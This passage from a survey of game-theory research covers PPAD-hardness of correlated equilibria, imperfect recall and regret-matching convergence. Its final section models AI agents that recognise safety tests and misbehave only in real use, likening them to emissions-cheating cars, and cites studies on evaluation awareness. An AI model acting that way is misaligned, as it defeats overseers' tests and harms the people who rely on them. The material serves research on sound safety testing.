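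For other fixed sets, one speed is not enough, because a point may be an average of images that lie far apart. The team therefore runs several copies of *f* at different speeds and requires the same averaging weights to work for all of them. At one of the speeds, the points that matter must lie close together, and one of them is almost a fixed point. The number of speeds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of points.

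OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced this multi-speed argument. According to the paper's disclosure, the researchers had studied fixed sets for most of a year and could already prove hardness for sets of constant size in low dimensions. They gave the model those results, then greatly simplified and rewrote its proof.

A rough fixed set is easy to find by starting at any point, applying *f* repeatedly and keeping every point, which gives an error of about 0.01 with 100 points. The hardness result therefore applies only when the permitted error is small compared with one divided by the number of points. In *d* dimensions, for any power *C* there is a power *c* such that finding a fixed set of at most *d*^*C* points with error *d*^(−*c*) is PPAD-hard.

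The same conditions apply to correlated equilibria, where the limit is on the **support**, the number of joint strategies from which the mediator draws. Under these conditions, the problem is PPAD-hard even for two players with quadratic payoffs. The theorem does not rule out a method that lists more joint strategies as the permitted error shrinks.

A further result covers games in which linear inequalities define the strategy sets and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own strategy. GPT-6 Astra also suggested one of the main steps here, replacing a quadratic term with linear constraints. The problem is PPAD-hard when the error is exponentially small and, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, also when the error is 1 over a power of the game's size. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but the researchers do not treat it as established until human experts have verified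 it.

Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that the problem is PPAD-complete. The November version of the earlier paper includes the October theorems and replaces the contraction result for correlated equilibria with a PPAD-hardness result.

Extensive-form games need a separate argument. A different group (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves in a November draft, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, that finding an exact correlated equilibrium in such games is no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD, provided players never forget what they knew or did. They first find an approximate Nash equilibrium and use it to choose a limited list of joint plans, then use a linear program to find exact probabilities for that list. A game with 100 endings needs at most 9,901 plans.

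They also prove that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete under certain limits on the support, roughly the square of the game's size. No one yet knows whether the problem remains hard without a limit. The group used GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive its results.

### Weaker equilibria

In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by using any rule that replaces recommended strategies with others. One response to hardness is to seek a weaker equilibrium that guarantees this for only some rules. In 2025, Daskalakis and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for rules that are linear functions of the recommended strategy. The same year, Zhang, Anagnostides and others handled richer families of rules, such as low-degree polynomials, in games where each payoff is linear in each player's own strategy.

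Anagnostides and colleagues extend this to concave games with a fixed number of players. Their algorithm takes time polynomial in 1/ε, and part of it uses the same repetition trick as for rough fixed sets. If a player starts at *x*₀ and applies a replacement rule *M* times, reaching *x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*_*M*, the average gain from using the rule once more on the first *M* points is

[*u*(*x*_*M*) − *u*(*x*₀)]/*M*,

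because all the terms in between cancel. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/*M*.

But when the allowed error is exponentially small, the problem is at least as hard as the contraction problem, even if each player has only one replacement rule. The May version proved that it becomes tractable again if the payoffs are quadratic, and the November version extends this to polynomials of any fixed degree.

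### An algorithm for Markov games

Another response is to look for large games with helpful structure. In a **Markov game**, players move through a series of states that everyone can observe, and their actions affect their payoffs and the next state. For example, a traffic coordinator might give self-driving cars their routes before departure, and each car could inspect its whole route before deciding whether to follow it. In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for finding correlated equilibria of this kind in games with a limited number of stages and a fixed number of players.

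The first section's example defeats the natural approach of solving the last stage first and working backwards, using the average payoff of each later stage. The coin toss averages 3/2, which favours continuing, but a player who sees "Stravinsky" in the plan does better to stop and take 5/4.

The algorithm avoids this by using a **constant-expectation correlated equilibrium** at every stage, in which a player expects the same payoff from obeying any recommendation. The coin toss does not meet this condition, because the first player expects 2 after "Bach" and 1 after "Stravinsky". If the recommendation is always Bach, the first player always expects 2 from continuing, so seeing the plan early gives no reason to stop. This is less fair than the coin toss, however, since the second player always gets 1.

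The algorithm finds such equilibria by trying many values for each player's constant payoff and solving a linear program for each combination. With 100 values per player, it solves 10,000 programs for two players and 10 billion for five. It also draws the recommendations for different states independently, so that a recommendation for one state reveals nothing about the others. With independent recommendations, the problem becomes PPAD-hard when there are many players, even with two stages, or when there are three players and the error must be exponentially small.

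### What decides the answer

Whether players can reach equilibrium depends on the number of players and strategies, the error allowed, and the type of equilibrium.

| Game | Equilibrium | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small enough for a table | Correlated | Optimistic learning works, with error about (log *T*)/*T* |
| Potential game | Nash | FTRL can take exponentially many rounds |
| Extensive-form game | Correlated | Learning works for a fixed error, but no learner can guarantee a small error quickly |
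| Concave game | Correlated | PPAD-hard when the error is small compared with the support |
| Concave game, fixed number of players | Restricted replacement rules | Efficient for moderate errors |
| Markov game, fixed number of players | Correlated | Efficient for moderate errors |

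## Does remembering more always help?

Most theory of extensive-form games assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Anagnostides has co-written two papers that drop this assumption, one led by Ratip Emin Berker and the other by Emanuel Tewolde. More memory never lowers the best payoff that a player acting alone can achieve, but in a game with other players it can leave everyone worse off, including the player whose memory improves.

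Designers of poker programs deliberately use models of the game in which players forget minor details, because the full game is too large to handle. A team whose members cannot communicate behaves like a single forgetful player, because whoever acts second does not know what the first member saw or did.

### The absentminded driver

In a game tree, an **information set** is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart, so the player has to use the same action probabilities at all of them. In poker, the points in one set may differ only in cards the player has never seen, which involves no forgetting. Under **imperfect recall**, a set also contains points that the player reached through different actions of their own or after learning different things. **Absentmindedness** is a more severe form in which a single path through the tree enters the same information set more than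 once, so the player cannot tell whether they have already faced the decision.

The standard example is a driver who passes several identical junctions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use a problem of this kind with three steps. Continuing twice and then exiting pays 10, continuing three times pays 1, and exiting any earlier pays 0. The driver can only choose a probability *c* of continuing, which is the same at every junction. The expected payoff is

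10*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³ = 10*c*² − 9*c*³.

The expected payoff is highest at *c* = 20/27, or about 0.74, where it is about 1.83. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so the driver has to randomise to earn more than 1. A driver who could count junctions would earn 10.

Always exiting is nevertheless a **CDT equilibrium** (named after causal decision theory), meaning that changing the choice at one decision point, with the rest of the strategy fixed, doesn't improve the payoff to first order. A driver who always exits and considers continuing just once expects to exit at the next junction and still earn 0, because earning 10 requires continuing twice in a row. A CDT equilibrium can therefore be as bad as the worst outcome in the game. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives a stricter test, in which the driver assumes that a new choice will apply at every junction. Always exiting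 fails that test, because continuing with even a small probability at each junction earns more than 0 on average.

### How much memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by their payoff without it. For the driver, this ratio is 10/1.83, or about 5.47. Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew, so the ratio does not include the benefit of seeing an opponent's cards.

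The team proves that, for a single player using the best available strategy, all the loss comes from absentmindedness and chance. Without either, the value of recall is exactly 1. Such a player can choose the best ending in advance, along with one action for each information set on the way there. Because no set comes up twice and nothing random happens, the player can follow this plan without remembering earlier moves.

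The team measures absentmindedness by the probability that a forgetful player who aims for a given ending reaches it. The driver's best ending needs two continuations and one exit. Continuing with probability 2/3 gives the driver the best chance of reaching it, which is (2/3)² × 1/3 = 4/27. The value of recall is therefore at most 27/4, or 6.75. The true figure is lower because the driver also earns 1 when they miss the last exit.

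The bound can be exact. In another example, a player must choose left *n*/2 times and then right *n*/2 times, but their memory resets after every move. Their best strategy is to toss a coin for each move, which succeeds with probability 1/2^*n*. With ten moves, memory raises the expected payoff 1,024-fold.

Chance matters when a player sees a random event and then forgets it. Suppose a player sees the roll of an *n*-sided die and must name the result twice, but has forgotten it by the second time. Forgetting lowers their chance of winning from 1 to 1/*n*. In any game without absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most a "branching factor" that counts chance outcomes along the tree. For games with both absentmindedness and forgotten chance events, the team multiplies the two bounds.

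### The investment bot

Berker and colleagues also describe a game in which memory hurts everyone. Alice has a small amount of money, say 0.01, and can decide after a free trial whether to let an investment bot manage it. The bot can cooperate or defect in the trial, and again if Alice gives it the money.

| Outcome | Bot earns | Alice earns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.01 |
| Bot defects in the trial | 0 | 0.02 |
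| Bot cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |
| Bot cooperates in the trial, then defects | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the bot cannot tell the trial from the real deal. If it cooperates with probability *p* and Alice trusts it, it earns 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*² on average. This rises until *p* = 1, so the bot always cooperates, because defecting is too likely to end the game during the trial. Alice knows this and trusts the bot, so the bot earns 2 and Alice earns 1.

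If the bot can remember the trial, its best plan is to cooperate there and then take the money. Alice expects this and walks away, so the bot gets 0 and she gets 0.01. The bot's value of recall is 0 whichever equilibrium is chosen, because each version of the game has essentially only one.

The harm comes from Alice's reaction. If she trusted the bot regardless, memory would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. A player acting alone faces no such reaction and can always ignore a memory, so remembering more cannot lower their best payoff.

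Their worst equilibrium can still get worse. In one single-player example, the only CDT equilibrium gives a utility of 1 before the player gains perfect recall, but afterwards there is a second one with a utility near zero. In this second equilibrium, the player avoids a good branch because they plan to act badly there, and they never correct the plan because they never reach the branch. Berker and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the equilibrium concept. They show that stricter versions of CDT and EDT equilibrium, which also take unreached decisions into account, remove the problem when the player gains perfect recall. But restoring only part of a player's memory can still produce a worse equilibrium under the stricter EDT version.

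### Why forgetful games are hard to solve

Finding the best strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard even for one player, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Berker and colleagues prove that computing the value of recall is NP-hard too. They also study which splits would help most when a designer can split only a few information sets. That problem stays NP-hard even if the designer can instantly look up the best payoff of any single-player game.

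The difficulty comes from the link with polynomials. A forgetful player's expected payoff is always a polynomial in their action probabilities, as with the driver's 10*c*² − 9*c*³. Conversely, any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem. For 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*, Tewolde and colleagues start with a fair coin toss that selects one of the two terms. If the first comes up, the player earns 4 by choosing "left" twice at information set *x* and once at *y*. If the second comes up, the player loses 6 by choosing "left" once each at *x*, *y* and *z*. On every other path, the payoff is 0. Solving forgetful decision problems in general is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials over sets of probabilities.

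With several players, a Nash equilibrium may not exist if each player must randomise separately at each information set. For a single player, efficient algorithms exist for a milder kind of forgetting called "A-loss recall", in which the player may forget which action they took at some earlier point but nothing else. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) show how to convert any game without absentmindedness into one with A-loss recall, although the converted game can be exponentially larger.

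In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) instead solve a series of increasingly large but tractable problems, each giving an upper limit on the best payoff. The limits converge to the best payoff for every single-player game, including absentminded ones, but reaching it may require solving a very large problem.

### One step of regret matching

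Tewolde and colleagues instead look for CDT equilibria, which are weaker but within reach of ordinary optimization methods. They test **regret matching**, a method that helped computers master poker. It keeps a running regret for each action and plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. A variant called regret matching⁺ (RM⁺) also resets negative regrets to zero after every round:

*r*[*a*] ← max(0, *r*[*a*] + *u*[*a*] − average payoff).

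Here *u*[*a*] is the sum of the payoffs action *a* would give at each decision point in the information set, each weighted by the probability of reaching that point. The average payoff weights each *u*[*a*] by the current probability of playing *a*.

If the driver starts with *c* = 0.5 and no regrets, continuing scores 5.75 and exiting scores 2.5, for an average of 4.125. The regret for continuing becomes 1.625. The regret for exiting would be −1.625, but RM⁺ resets it to 0, so the driver next continues with certainty. Now continuing scores 3 and exiting scores 10, which raises the regret for exiting to 7. The new probability of continuing is 1.625/(1.625 + 7), or about 0.19. The next four values are 0.38, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.74, close to the optimum of 20/27. The method has no step size to tune, which is convenient but also explains the large early swings.

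### The benchmark study

Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems of three types, with trees ranging from 86 to about 23 million nodes. In simulation problems, an agent cannot tell tests from real use. In detection problems, an agent searches a network for members of hidden groups but must forget every unsuitable candidate it checks. The third type consists of random trees.

The team compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum, with seven methods that look for CDT equilibria. Most runs had to finish within four hours and 6,000 iterations.

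| Solver | Converged | Matched the best payoff found | Average convergence rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.84 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% | 4.24 |
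| Predictive RM⁺ | 80.3% | 70.5% | 3.99 |

Gurobi took 1 hour 42 minutes on a simulation problem with 34,000 nodes, while regret matching found the same payoff in 2.5 seconds. On the largest random tree, regret matching finished in 23 minutes and gradient descent in 3 hours 37 minutes.

Regret matching had less of an advantage over AMSGrad, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. AMSGrad converged on more problems than any other method and took only 13 minutes on that largest tree. But the team ran it with 27 combinations of settings and reported the best result for each problem, whereas regret matching needs no settings. Regret matching's clearest advantage is that it found the best payoff more often.

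No method that stops at a CDT equilibrium can guarantee a good payoff. One of the paper's examples is the function (*x*^*k* − ε)²/ε for *x* from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1 and *k* = 10, its maximum is 8.1, at *x* = 1. But from about 79% of starting points, gradient descent and regret matching end at *x* = 0, where the value is 0.1.

### Convergence guarantees

The benchmark showed that regret matching worked well but gave no proof that it would converge. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) prove that RM⁺ converges. They treat each information set as a separate player, and these players all share one payoff. Without absentmindedness, this is a potential game. The proof also covers the more general polynomials that absentmindedness creates.

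In potential games, RM⁺ gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium in about 1/ε⁴ rounds when players take turns updating. It reaches an approximate CDT equilibrium at the same rate if the regrets start at a suitable positive level. If they start at zero, as usual, the guarantee weakens to 1/ε⁸ rounds. For an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the first bound is 10,000 rounds and the weaker one is 100 million.

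Plain regret matching can be far slower, needing a number of rounds that grows exponentially with *m* in some two-player games with shared payoffs and *m* actions each. As with follow the regularized leader, old results weigh too heavily, because the method does not retry an action until its negative regret is gone. RM⁺ avoids this by erasing negative regrets. The team also proves that gradually discounting old regrets improves regret matching's bound for potential games to 1/ε².

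RM⁺ does not need the discounting. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) answer a question that Anagnostides and colleagues had left open, proving in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* that if players in a potential game take turns, each player's total regret under RM⁺ never exceeds a fixed limit. With ten actions, regrets that start at zero and a shared function that varies by at most 1, the limit is 3. The limit exists because regrets can grow only when a player's update raises the shared function, which has a maximum.

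This gives a rate of 1/ε² in potential games if the only players who update are those who can still gain more than ε. The same rate holds for problems with a single information set, such as the driver's. With several information sets and regrets that start at zero, the constant in this rate depends on the path the algorithm takes, so the worst-case guarantee is still 1/ε⁸.

### Private data and safety tests

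Berker and colleagues argue that models of imperfect recall apply more directly to AI systems than to people. Nobody can predict what a person will forget, but a designer can build a system to discard certain information. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be more willing to reveal their HIV status if the system deletes everything it learns about unsuitable candidates. An inventor could likewise show an idea to a forgetful AI agent acting for an investor, with less risk that the investor would steal it.

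Their other application is safety testing. A test is informative only if the agent cannot distinguish it from real use. Otherwise the agent can behave well only until its release, much as some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions only during them. Tewolde and colleagues add that the agent must forget earlier tests.

One of their small examples shows why. An agent in real use earns 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving. Before release, the tester runs a simulated test with probability 4/5 and, if it does, runs a second with the same probability. Misbehaving in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. If the agent cannot tell these situations apart, its best strategy is to behave about 55% of the time, and it misbehaves in real use in about 22% of runs. If it can count its earlier decisions, it behaves twice and misbehaves the third time, because a third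 decision must be real. It then misbehaves in real use in 64% of runs. Memory helps the agent here because the tester follows a fixed plan and, unlike Alice, cannot respond by refusing to deal with it.

These arguments come from mathematical models, and neither team tested an AI system. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that current frontier models can often recognise tests. However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that merely telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance.
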